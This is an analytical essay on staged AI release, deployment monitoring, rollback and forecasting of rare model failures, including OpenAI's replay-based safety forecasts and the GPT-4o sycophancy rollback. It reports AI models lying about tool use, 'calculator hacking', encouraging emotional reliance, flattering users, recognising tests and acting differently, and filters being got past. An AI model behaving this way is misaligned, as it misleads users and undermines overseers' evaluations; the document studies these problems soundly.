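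Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that in the first stage, the partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software within about a month. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects with the model, which flagged 6,202 possible flaws as serious. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, had checked 1,752 of these and found that 90.6% were real flaws and 62.4% were both real and serious. These percentages are more informative than the totals because they show how often the model is wrong. Anthropic uses them to estimate that the scan found nearly 3,900 serious flaws, assuming that the unchecked reports are like the checked ones.

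The stage also showed that the slow part was now fixing flaws rather than finding them. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to software maintainers, who had fixed 75, although many of the reports were recent. Several maintainers said they were short of people, and some asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly. No benchmark could have revealed this delay, because it depends on how many volunteers maintain open-source software and how much time they have. OpenAI has disclosed less. It said that early users of GPT-5.5-Cyber had confirmed serious flaws, and it left the details for a later report.

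The partners did not test Fable 5's filters, on which the public release depended. They were using Mythos Preview for security work, which the filters exist to block. Anthropic separately paid outsiders to attack the filters, and in over 1,000 hours nobody found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a whole class of forbidden answers. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short trial. Three days after the public release, the US government restricted the model because Amazon researchers had found a way past some of the filters, and Anthropic withdrew it until 1 July. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that weaker models could do everything the researchers had shown.

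Anthropic also did not fully control who was in the first stage. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a few members of a private online forum gained access to the model on the day Anthropic announced the programme. According to Fortune (2026), one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group guessed the model's location using leaked information about Anthropic's habits. They had apparently not used it for attacks. Still, a study of how "vetted defenders" used Mythos that month would have missed some of its users.

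### The rule of three

Suppose a stage ends without a single failure. How high could the failure rate still be? If a system fails independently in a share p of its uses, the chance of n uses without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

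p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true rate were above 3/n, a run of this length would be free of failures less than one time in twenty. In Mayo's terms, the stage has severely tested the claim that the rate is below 3/n, but not the claim that the system never fails. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

The rule also shows how little 1,000 hours of attacks can prove. If each hour is about equally likely to produce a universal jailbreak, the result is compatible with one every 333 hours on average. A hundred attackers working full time would put in that many hours within a day. Real attackers also learn from one another's failures, so their later hours are likely to be more productive than their early ones.

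### An AI that prescribes acne cream

Utah is running a pilot that reduces physician supervision in stages. On 5 October 2026 Nolla Health, a New York company, began offering acne prescriptions that an AI writes from photographs of the patient's face and a medical history. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) describes the arrangements. The AI can choose from eight creams and gels. At first, no patient gets a prescription until a physician has approved it. After 100 patients, the AI starts prescribing on its own, and a physician goes over its decisions every week until the total reaches 500. From then on, a physician checks at least 10% of them once a month.

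If the physicians find nothing wrong with the first 100 prescriptions, the 95% upper bound on the rate of bad ones is about 3%. After 500 clean cases, it is 0.6%. One bad prescription among the 500 would raise it to about 0.95%. Whether 0.6% is low enough depends on the harm. Nolla's chief executive says the most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. Most people would accept those in one patient out of 170, but not serious injury at the same rate.

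These bounds assume that the physicians catch every mistake. If they catch half, the bounds double, to 6% and 1.2%, because the pilot provides only half as many effective tests. A physician who reads the AI's recommendation before forming an opinion may well miss some errors. Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah* reports that Nolla must notify the state of any adverse event within 24 hours and tell it how often the AI and the physicians agree. But they can agree and both be wrong, because a physician looking at the same poor photograph may make the same mistake as the AI.

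Spot checks are slow to find rare errors. To bring the upper bound on the error rate down to one in 1,000, physicians would need to read about 3,000 prescriptions without finding a bad one. At a 10% sampling rate, the AI would have written 30,000 by then.

Nolla says it tested the system on more than 10,000 cases before the pilot, but has not said whether all of them went well. If they did, the upper bound on the failure rate for those cases would be 0.03%, one twentieth of the lowest bound the first 500 patients could provide. Each patient's case is more informative, though, because the patients are the people who will use the product, with their own lighting, cameras and incomplete medical histories.

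A bound also applies only to the mix of cases that produced it. Utah's earlier pilot with the company Doctronic lets an AI renew prescriptions for 192 drugs. Stanford's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that physicians check the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. If all 1,250 go well, the overall bound is 0.24%, which is lower than Nolla's. But with one renewal per patient, the average drug is renewed only six or seven times, and six or seven clean cases are compatible with a failure rate above a third. Nolla's 500 patients are spread over eight medicines, so the average medicine has about 62 patients and a bound of nearly 5%.

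A Utah official told KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* that the office receives monthly reports on the number of patients and their outcomes, and hopes to judge whether the business is beneficial. The reports may show how many patients' skin improved, but without a comparison group they will not show how many would have improved with an over-the-counter cream. John Whyte of the American Medical Association says that an AI practising alone should have to meet the same standards as people, and doubts that it can. Testing whether it can would also require comparing the AI with physicians who prescribe for similar patients.

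### From a hundred users to a billion

Chatbots, unlike acne creams, have a billion users. The table applies the rule of three to stages of different sizes in which no harm was observed. The third column shows how many of 1.2 billion users could still be harmed if the true rate were at the rule's upper bound. The fourth shows the chance that a harm affecting one user in ten million would have appeared during the stage.

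| Users in a clean stage | 95% upper bound | Possible cases among 1.2 billion users | Chance of seeing a one-in-ten-million harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 36 million | 0.001% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 7.2 million | 0.005% |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 36,000 | 1% |
| 30 million | 0.00001% | 120 | 95% |

A trial with 100,000 people is very large by medical standards, but it would still have a 99% chance of missing this harm. The developer should nevertheless expect the harm to affect 120 people once everyone has the system.

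The same arithmetic can help a developer decide how fast to expand. After n clean uses, the bound on the failure rate is 3/n. If the next stage is k times as large, the developer should expect at most about 3k failures in it, whatever n was. Growing tenfold at each stage risks about 30 failures per stage, while jumping from 100,000 users to 1.2 billion risks 36,000. Doubling each time lowers the figure to 6, but getting from 100 users to 1.2 billion then takes 24 stages. If each stage lasts a month, that is two years, compared with eight months for tenfold steps. The right pace depends on how bad one failure would be and what people lose by waiting.

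### What a larger sample does not show

All of these figures are calculated as if the people in a stage were a random sample of the system's eventual users, but early users rarely are. Suppose a chatbot harms one in a hundred of its users under 18 and nobody else, and minors make up 5% of the public. The overall rate of harm is then one in 2,000. If a stage included a million adults and no minors, it would show no harm, and the developer would put the upper bound at three in a million. The true rate would be more than 150 times higher.

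Nolla's pilot is open only to adults with mild or moderate acne, and excludes people who are pregnant or have weakened immune systems. These limits sensibly protect patients, but they mean the pilot provides no evidence about the people it excludes. The company's chief medical adviser hopes eventually to treat patients from the age of 13, who would need their own stage. Project Glasswing is a more extreme case. Anthropic chose its partners for being trustworthy, so their conduct is very weak evidence of what criminals would do with the same model.

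*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes that a neutral board should decide who gets early access. The board could pick a wider range of users than a company would, though it would still struggle to recruit a representative sample of people who would misuse the system, such as fraudsters. It could also protect auditors who fear that the company will cut off their access for publishing unflattering results. If critics keep quiet, a release stage will seem to have revealed fewer problems than it did.

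Staged release also misses slow harms, because the stages are too short. If a tool erodes a skill over three years, a three-month stage will not detect the loss, however many users it includes. The rule of three accounts for the number of users but not for how long they use the tool. The first Glasswing partners had their model for about two months before Anthropic released a successor to the public.

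Other effects depend on how many people have the system. A bank's staff may spot ten AI-written fraud letters a day but be overwhelmed by ten thousand. Maintainers in Project Glasswing were overloaded in this way, and a small first group was enough to reveal the problem. Often a small group won't be enough, and a developer who extrapolates from a small share of users risks large errors like those in the job-site example.

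The system may also change between stages. Anthropic tried out Mythos Preview with its partners and then released Fable 5, a later model. The partners' experience is evidence about Fable 5 to the extent that the two models behave alike, which Anthropic had to establish with separate tests.

### Forecasting rare failures

The rule of three counts only whether the system failed in each case, but a developer can often also find out how close it came to failing. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so a prompt that gets a refusal on one attempt might get a dangerous answer once in a million attempts. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this chance the prompt's elicitation probability. A developer with access to the model's internal probabilities can calculate the chance of a particular dangerous answer without running the prompt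 a million times.

Most prompts have a negligible elicitation probability, and the danger comes from the few with the highest. Jones and colleagues found that the highest elicitation probability rises in a regular way as the number of prompts increases. If that probability is written as 10^−x, x shrinks by roughly the same ratio each time the number of prompts rises tenfold.

For example, suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a one-in-a-million chance of producing instructions for a poison, so x is 6. The worst of 1,000 has a chance of one in 10,000, so x is 4, or two-thirds as large. The developer can then expect x to be about 2.67 for 10,000 prompts, a chance of one in 460, and about 1.78 for 100,000 prompts, a chance of one in 60. Although the test contained no dangerous answers, the developer has reason to expect some from a larger release. The actual method fits a line to the ten highest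 scores in the test. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records, justifies this method.

Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances, using two Claude models from 2024 and their untuned versions. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true figure in 86% of cases. Across a wider range of test sizes, the average error was about fiftyfold. They underestimated the risk 34% of the time, while a simpler statistical method did so 72% of the time. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they reassure a developer who should be worried.

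A factor of ten is a large error for most purposes, but developers deciding whether to expand from a thousand users to a million have usually had to guess from the absence of failures so far. The main limitation is the assumption that test prompts come from the same source as the prompts in use. Jones and colleagues ensured this by giving another model the same instructions to generate both sets. Real users are more varied, and attackers change their prompts when the old ones fail. A limited release can supply more realistic prompts for the forecast but, as Jones and colleagues note, not the prompts that people will think of later.

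### Stages required by law

The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, regulates some trials on the public. Articles 60 and 61 apply when developers test certain high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, in real conditions before putting them on the market and outside the sandboxes that national authorities supervise. An authority must approve the developer's plan, which sets out the test's aims, method, participants and monitoring. The test can last up to six months and may be extended by six more. Participants must give informed consent and may leave at any time without giving a reason. Tests of police systems are exempt from the consent requirement if asking for consent would prevent the test, provided that the test does not harm the people involved. The developer must also be able to reverse or disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions.

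These rules cover much of what van de Poel asks of a responsible experiment. Requiring reversible outcomes works well for the job applicants, since an employer can reconsider someone the software rejected. It would be hard to apply this requirement to a chatbot that teaches, because nobody can reverse what a pupil has learned from it. The rules are less effective for producing knowledge. They do not require a comparison group, a year is too short to detect slow harms, and people who consent to having an AI judge their job application may differ from those who refuse. That last problem is worth accepting for the sake of consent, but whoever reads the results should allow for it.

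Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risks of AI depend on how people build and govern it. He has proposed a compulsory stage earlier in the process, inside the company. A developer with a much more capable new model would by law have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to advance the next frontier models. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a qualified agency could extend the wait, and work on safety would be exempt. The wait is meant to stop each model from immediately speeding up the creation of a stronger one. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that METR had found Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help.

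A ninety-day wait would help only if people spent it testing the new model and could act on what they found, so Amodei's plan includes compulsory tests and regulators who can block a model's internal use. Two or three months is enough to find faults that appear within hours or days of work, like those OpenAI discovered in its long-running model. But a model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test could reveal little in that time.

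Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version and delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical newsletter, objects that outsiders cannot check any of this. Nobody else saw the original training date, and the company decides what counts as safety work, which it may do during the 14 days, and what counts as making models more capable. This is a good objection to voluntary waits, but a weaker one to the law Amodei proposes, which would place outside evaluators with employee-like access in every frontier company.

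### When rivals are close behind

Staged release delays a developer, and competitors can use the delay to catch up. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April. Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) reported that by 7 May, tests suggested GPT-5.5 was nearly as good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and OpenAI had already released it to the public with its standard safeguards. Tech Trenches quotes Amodei as writing in October that holding Mythos back from February to June had probably erased much of Anthropic's several-month lead.

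The sequence in June looks like the effect of such pressure. On 2 June Anthropic wrote that it had yet to develop the safeguards a general release would need. On 9 June it released Fable 5 with safeguards it considered strong enough. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out that less than three months had passed since the company judged that no existing safeguards would do. Anthropic had doubled the staff working on the problem in the month before the launch, so it may simply have finished the work that week. It also said that, to release the model quickly, it had accepted filters that block many harmless requests.

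A shorter stage can be justified when rivals have published something equivalent, because holding a model back then protects people less, as OpenAI concluded about GPT-2. But each company that shortens its stages for this reason gives the next more reason to do the same, and all of them may end up with shorter stages than any would have chosen alone. Amodei uses this to argue that the rules should be compulsory, as they are for aircraft and medicines, so that careful companies do not lose out to careless ones. A law can do this only for the companies it covers. Amodei rejects a complete halt because he does not want authoritarian states to develop the technology first, and by that standard the stages together can last no longer than the lead over developers in those states.

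## Access through a company's servers

A developer can hold back the next stage of a release only while it still controls who may use the system. It keeps that control when it offers the system through an API or an app such as ChatGPT, because both run on the company's servers.

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) explains the reasoning behind this arrangement by distinguishing between a model as a file that people can copy and as a tool that they can use. A developer that shares the file cannot allow good uses while preventing bad ones. In 2019, Microsoft researchers published a chatbot called DialoGPT without the last piece of code it needed to produce text, because its replies were often offensive. Users could not generate text with it unless they found substitute code online, which gave them unrestricted use. A developer that keeps the file and lets people use the model through its servers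 can permit some uses and forbid others. With GPT-3, OpenAI allowed customers to extract keywords from a text, forbade spam, and decided case by case whether to allow social media posts.

Shevlane calls this structured access and divides it into two kinds of control. Use controls govern who may use a model and for what. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from bypassing the use controls by altering the model or building their own copy.

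Irene Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* places API access on a six-level scale: fully closed, staged, hosted, API, downloadable and fully open. Hosted access lets people do little more than type in requests. An API can also let them fine-tune a model (train it further on their own examples) while the provider still tracks what they do. More open release lets outsiders do more research but makes the risks harder for developers to control.

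### The provider as experimenter

Shevlane and Solaiman were writing about safety, but the same powers are useful to an experimenter. The table shows what each power controls and what happens to it when a developer publishes the weights.

| What the provider holds | What it controls in an experiment | With open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Keeps the experimental system the same, or changes it on a known date | Users choose a version and can alter it |
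| Standing instructions | Set part of the initial conditions | Users write their own |
| User list | Decides who gets the system, and can hold back a random comparison group | Anyone can download it |
| Rate limits | Cap how much each user gets, like the dose in a drug trial | Only the user's hardware sets a limit |
| Logs | Record what the system was asked and what it did | The developer sees only what users report |
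| Off switch | Ends the intervention | Downloaded copies keep running |

The provider shares some of this control with its customers, who add their own instructions and connect their own tools. Shevlane describes how a company could build a mathematics tutor on GPT-3 by putting a few sample exchanges before every question, including one in which the tutor declines to discuss an election. The company sets these samples as part of the starting conditions, but OpenAI can read them and notice if they change.

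When a model's weights are open, there are also more versions of it to test. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, point out that a safety test covers one particular model, whereas people who download it retrain it, merge it with others and connect it to tools. Toh and Jain cite researchers who removed the safety training from Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, for less than $200. Other researchers did something similar to a closed model through its fine-tuning API, but there the provider could detect the attempt and cut off the customer.

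API access gives the provider good control over a deployment, but outsiders get only as much control as the provider allows. For some experiments, open weights give them more. A psychologist who downloads a model can run the same version in five years' time, and so can anyone repeating the study. A psychologist who uses an API depends on the provider to keep the version available, which did not happen for the researchers whose model began refusing requests in the middle of a cybersecurity study.

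### Replaying real conversations

A provider can use its logs to test a new model on real past conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this.

1. They pick messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. They discard the current model's reply and have the unreleased model write a new one.
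3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has recorded before.
4. They fix the instructions by which a grading model recognises each kind of misbehaviour, and count how often it occurs. That rate is the forecast.
5. After release, they apply the same grading to real conversations with the new model and compare the results with the forecast.

The second step is a controlled experiment that doesn't require releasing a model. Both models reply to the same conversation opening, so differences between users cannot explain why one model lies more than the other. Nobody can observe the same worker in the same week both with and without an assistant, but OpenAI can come close to observing both outcomes for a single reply. To continue the conversation past that reply, OpenAI has to simulate the user, who would have answered the new reply differently. In early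 trials, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four deployments between August 2025 and March 2026, those of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 in the versions that reason before answering. They used conversations only from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and left out business customers, API traffic, the programming tool Codex and any conversation with an attached file. The forecasts therefore cover only part of OpenAI's traffic, which excludes the products that other companies build with its models.

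The researchers tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to lying about the results of a web search. One comparison was with OpenAI's existing test, which covers nine of the 20 kinds and uses difficult prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. For those nine kinds, across three releases, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The replays correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 (92%), and the difficult prompts did so in seven (54%).

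Thirteen cases is a small sample, and three of the older test's six misses concerned extremist content, for which it had recorded no failures in any model and so gave no prediction. When small changes are included, the replays were right in 20 of 27 cases and the older test in 16. The replays also didn't require anyone to write a separate test for each behaviour.

### How good the forecasts were

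Predicting a behaviour's rate is harder than predicting whether it will rise or fall. Across all 20 behaviours and three releases, the correlation between forecast and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so if the forecast was 15 cases in 100,000 replies, the actual rate might be 10.

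The correlation is less impressive than it looks, because assuming that nothing would change would have done almost as well. In the figures that Williams and colleagues publish for GPT-5.4, the correlation with the actual rates works out at about 0.88 for the forecasts and 0.87 for the old rates of GPT-5.2. Both correlations are high because some behaviours are a hundred times as common as others, and they stay that way from one model to the next.

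In the formal comparison, too, the replays beat the assumption of unchanged rates for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but not on average. They did better for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only three of the other nine. Williams and colleagues reasonably care most about the large changes, but a developer doesn't know before release which rates will change a lot, so it can't rely on the replays only in those cases.

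The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, as cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Helping with violent crime | 25 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

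Lying about tools tripled, almost exactly as the replays predicted. Their worst prediction was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do sums while acting as if it had searched for something. This was 21 times as common as predicted, whereas a prediction of no change would have been off by a factor of about three. Williams and colleagues accept that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the current method.

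Williams and colleagues also kept an unusually full record of their forecasts, so readers can see the earlier versions as well as the last. They registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. After the release they made the replays more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The original forecasts did not significantly beat either the difficult prompts or the assumption of no change. The revised ones clearly beat the difficult prompts until the team corrected a mistake that had put those prompts at a disadvantage. Chance would produce the remaining advantage about one time in twenty, and the team does not treat it as confirmed.

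The search for new misbehaviour has had one success, calculator hacking, and only in hindsight. The behaviour first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the audit would have found it before release if OpenAI had been running it then. An audit of about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4 found nothing new. That rules out new kinds of misbehaviour more common than about one in 35,000, provided the audit detects anything that occurs at least ten times. OpenAI does not expect the replays to measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages, so it still needs tests designed to provoke rare and dangerous failures.

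### Where the errors came from

A forecast can fail because the replay differs from real use, or because people start different conversations after the new model is released. Williams and colleagues separated these causes by replaying GPT-5.4, after its release, on its real conversations with users.

- *An unrealistic replay.* They compared GPT-5.4's replies in the replay with its real replies to the same kind of openings. Any difference has to come from the set-up, for example from a web search that returns different results.
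- *Changed conversations.* They compared GPT-5.4's replayed replies to openings from the GPT-5.2 period with its replayed replies to openings from its own period. The model and the set-up are the same, so any difference comes from what people were asking.

The set-up caused the largest errors, including most of the error for calculator hacking. With a perfectly realistic replay, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main fault was a difference between the software that ran the replays and the software that serves the public. They have since corrected this difference.

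This matters to the sceptic's second premise, that nobody controls the initial conditions of a release. OpenAI did not control what people would ask GPT-5.4, but it measured how much the change in their questions affected the forecasts and found that the effect was small. The result applies to successive versions of one chatbot over a few months. Williams and colleagues warn against extending it to a model that can do something quite new, because people would ask for things that do not appear in old conversations.

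They also found that the rate of a misbehaviour typically varied more from week to week under a single model than it changed when a new model arrived, though the largest changes did come with new models. Part of the reason is that OpenAI kept adjusting its standing instructions and other settings during each deployment. So if lies about tools become more common in the month after a launch, the new model may not be the cause. A provider could check by keeping a random share of its users on the old model during the same weeks, because it controls both the version and the user list.

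### When the model recognises a test

If a model recognises that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, the test is a poorer guide to how the model behaves in real use. Replays should reduce evaluation awareness because they begin with something a real person wrote.

Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 records of its own work and asked whether each came from real use or from a test. It labelled at least 98.9% of the records from standard tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replays. Exam-style questions and requests for a file called "solution.py" were obvious signs of a test. The researchers also searched the model's written reasoning for remarks about being evaluated. These appeared in 0.018% of real conversations and in between 1.2% and 26.8% of tests for misaligned behaviour. On every measure, the rate in replays was within a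 factor of 2.6 of the rate in real use.

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six OpenAI models behaved in a safety test and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the test, whereas people usually worry that models behave better when they know someone is watching. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that the test was about respecting warnings and that the gap ranged from 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

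The explanation seems to be what the models thought the test was for. Some thought it tested whether they could resist malicious instructions planted in their material, in which case ignoring a warning would be the right answer. According to Infobae, models succeeded in 61.3% of attempts when they guessed the purpose correctly and 22.8% when they made this mistake. Hsu and Arnesen tested this explanation in an experiment. Telling a model only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the right purpose substantially raised its score, and telling it the wrong one substantially lowered it.

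A developer therefore can't correct a test score by assuming that it makes the model look better than it is. The study covers only six models, and the real situations only roughly matched those in the test. A model that hides its aims also remains a danger, since it would have a reason to work out what the testers wanted and supply it.

Replays are hardest to make convincing for agents, whose work may depend on hundreds of responses from files, websites and other programs. OpenAI can't let an unreleased model act on live systems to find out whether it would damage them. Williams and colleagues instead had another model imitate the responses, and tried this on about 120,000 records of OpenAI staff using Codex. They showed a third model one real and one simulated ending and asked which was real. At first it mistook the simulated ending for the real one 11.6% of the time. When the imitating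 model could consult the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, a store of past responses and read-only network services, the figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

The judge was GPT-5.4, and a stronger model may notice more. Infobae reports that OpenAI, in its December statement on measuring alignment, acknowledged that each generation of models recognises tests more easily and that inconsistent imitated responses can reveal even a replay. But a model's suspicion doesn't prove that a simulation is bad. One commenter in the forum discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* notes that models also start talking about tests in real use, for instance when a tool fails or a file has changed since they last read it.

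### What the forecasts are about

OpenAI's forecasts meet much of Mayo's standard for a severe test. The company gave a number for each behaviour, fixed the method of measurement, and could have been wrong, as it was about calculator hacking. The release then served as the test. The forum post argues that safety evaluations in general should be forecasts with scorecards after release. This would be a considerable improvement on companies announcing that they have learned from deployment without saying what they had expected.

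The release tested a prediction about the model's replies. Graders read the model's last reply and decide whether it falls into a category, but they do not follow the user. For example, "encouraging emotional reliance" means that the model wrote something that invites unhealthy dependence. GPT-5.4 did so in about 32 replies per 100,000, three times the forecast, but the figure doesn't show how many people became dependent, or whether they would have been lonelier without the chatbot. To find that out, researchers would need to measure the users and compare them with similar people who did not have the model. Likewise, a perfect forecast of what a chatbot will say to pupils would not show whether they learn more or less algebra.

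The same graders also produce the forecast and the result. If they overlook half of all lies, the forecast may match the result exactly while the true rate is twice as high. For several kinds of misbehaviour, the graders infer what the model intended from its written reasoning, and Williams and colleagues warn that future models may reason less openly.

### Where the provider's control ends

Shutting off a model doesn't stop the consequences of what it has already done. This mattered less when models only wrote text. An agent can send an email, delete a customer's files or break into a company's systems, as happened in the tests that reached real companies. The provider's logs will contain the command that sent the email, but probably not what the recipient did with the email. As models do more of their work on other people's systems, providers record a smaller share of what happens.

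A model's answers can also help to train its rivals, which is called distillation. NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* carries a November 2026 Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a model made by Alibaba. Distillation is common and not illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms. It can't reproduce everything a leading model can do. A US official told Reuters that the US government considers large-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

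Shevlane had proposed quotas on requests as a defence against this kind of copying. Quotas can make it slower and more expensive, but a single customer asking 14 questions a day would collect 5,000 answers within a year. Larger operations can spread their requests over many accounts. In a memo quoted by ASIS International, the White House accuses foreign groups of using "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" to avoid detection.

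Distillation weakens several of the provider's controls. If one organisation holds many accounts, the provider doesn't really know who its users are, and its logs mix ordinary people with programs that collect answers. If the provider withdraws the original model, the one trained on its answers stays in use. A comparison group is also less separate than it seems if its members use a rival product trained on answers from the model under test.

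People can escape a provider's rules without copying its model, by switching to another provider. DW reported in July 2026 that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, matched or beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in some tests at a fraction of the cost. If a provider tightens its filters and fraudulent requests fall by half, the fraudsters may have given up, or they may be sending the same requests to another company's model. The provider's logs would look the same either way, but the public is safer only if the fraudsters gave up. Medical researchers have a similar problem when patients drop out of a trial, but they can phone those patients to find out what happened to them.

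### Checking the logs from outside

OpenAI's forecasts are convincing partly because OpenAI published its failures. Nobody outside the company could have discovered the error about calculator hacking, because only OpenAI has the conversations. Shevlane's doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, already describes the question of how people were using GPT-3 as a missed opportunity for academic research.

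Outsiders can use public conversations instead. WildChat is a collection of exchanges from 2023 and 2024, whose users got free access to ChatGPT in return for letting researchers publish them. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these with each of three models. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's own recent data. Predictions from the WildChat replays about which of two models would misbehave less in a given way were correct 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Outsiders usually can't read a model's reasoning either. Withholding it from the graders raised the average error for misaligned behaviour from 2.5 to 3.1, but this difference could be due to chance.

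An outsider can replay WildChat conversations to make a rough forecast without the company's help, and can use the same conversations to compare companies. But Williams and colleagues could measure their forecast errors only because they had OpenAI's real figures. An outsider who replays WildChat with another company's model can't check whether the forecast was right. The conversations also come from ChatGPT, so they may suit OpenAI's models better than others, and they provide little information about agents.

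Shevlane suggests ways of giving researchers more access without giving away the model. A researcher could send the developer a program that analyses the model, and the developer would run it and return the results. Vetted researchers could get deeper access if they agreed not to share anything that would help others copy the model. He also suggests a central organisation that would host models for developers who cannot afford the infrastructure, and make consistent decisions about who may do what with them. He proposed running researchers' programs as a way to study how models work inside, but the same arrangement would also work for logs. An outside group could write the grading instructions, have the company run them on a random sample of conversations, and publish the counts without reading anyone's messages. The group would still have to trust the company to draw the sample honestly,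 unless an auditor could inspect the systems that store the logs.

Companies have commercial reasons to refuse, and Shevlane accepts that structured access may concentrate power in their hands. He replies that publishing the weights would not give the public a say either, because people who download a model can use it as they like but gain no power over how others use it. He thinks governments or independent bodies have to set rules for access to give the public that say, and these could include a minimum level of access for outside researchers. Toh and Jain go further and would have regulators decide who may use the most capable systems, with a record of every use. An independent body would then know that the records exist and could demand to see them. The scheme would also create a detailed file on what people ask machines in private, so whoever keeps it would need strict limits on who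 may read it and for how long.

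## Rollback, withdrawal and recall

A provider that keeps a model on its own servers can also withdraw it, or roll it back by replacing the current version with an earlier one. Recall is a broader term for any withdrawal or correction of a system already released to users, whether voluntary or ordered by a regulator.

A recall ends the intervention, and Kroes counts the power to do that as part of an experimenter's control. A recall also lets people see what happens once the system is gone, which may be evidence of what the system was doing. But a company can quickly switch off a model without learning anything from its removal.

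### Deciding when to stop

In large drug trials, a committee independent of the drug's maker usually reviews the results while patients are still taking the drug. The researchers have written down beforehand what result should end the trial. An AI developer that can shut off its system has the committee's power but may have no such rule. By the time it sees bad results, it has already announced the product and has reasons to explain them away.

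A stopping rule has to allow for false alarms. Suppose a developer compares complaints about a new version with complaints about the old one every day for two weeks, and rolls back the first time the gap is so large that chance alone would produce it only one day in twenty. If the new version is no worse and the days are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or about 51%. To reduce this to 5%, the developer would have to wait for a gap that chance produces only about one day in 270, which would make it slower to notice a modest but real harm. The developer should accept many false alarms if the fault might kill someone, but waiting may be better if the fault only makes the model less pleasant.

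### The sycophancy rollback

OpenAI had no rule for flattery when it updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, in April 2025. OpenAI's short notice *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* announced that the company had withdrawn the update. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May 2025, explained how the update had passed the company's checks.

OpenAI began rolling out the new version of the model on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. It monitored early use over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was behaving badly. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late on Sunday, staff changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. Because the rollout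 took only about a day, there was no stage at which a smaller group could have revealed the problem.

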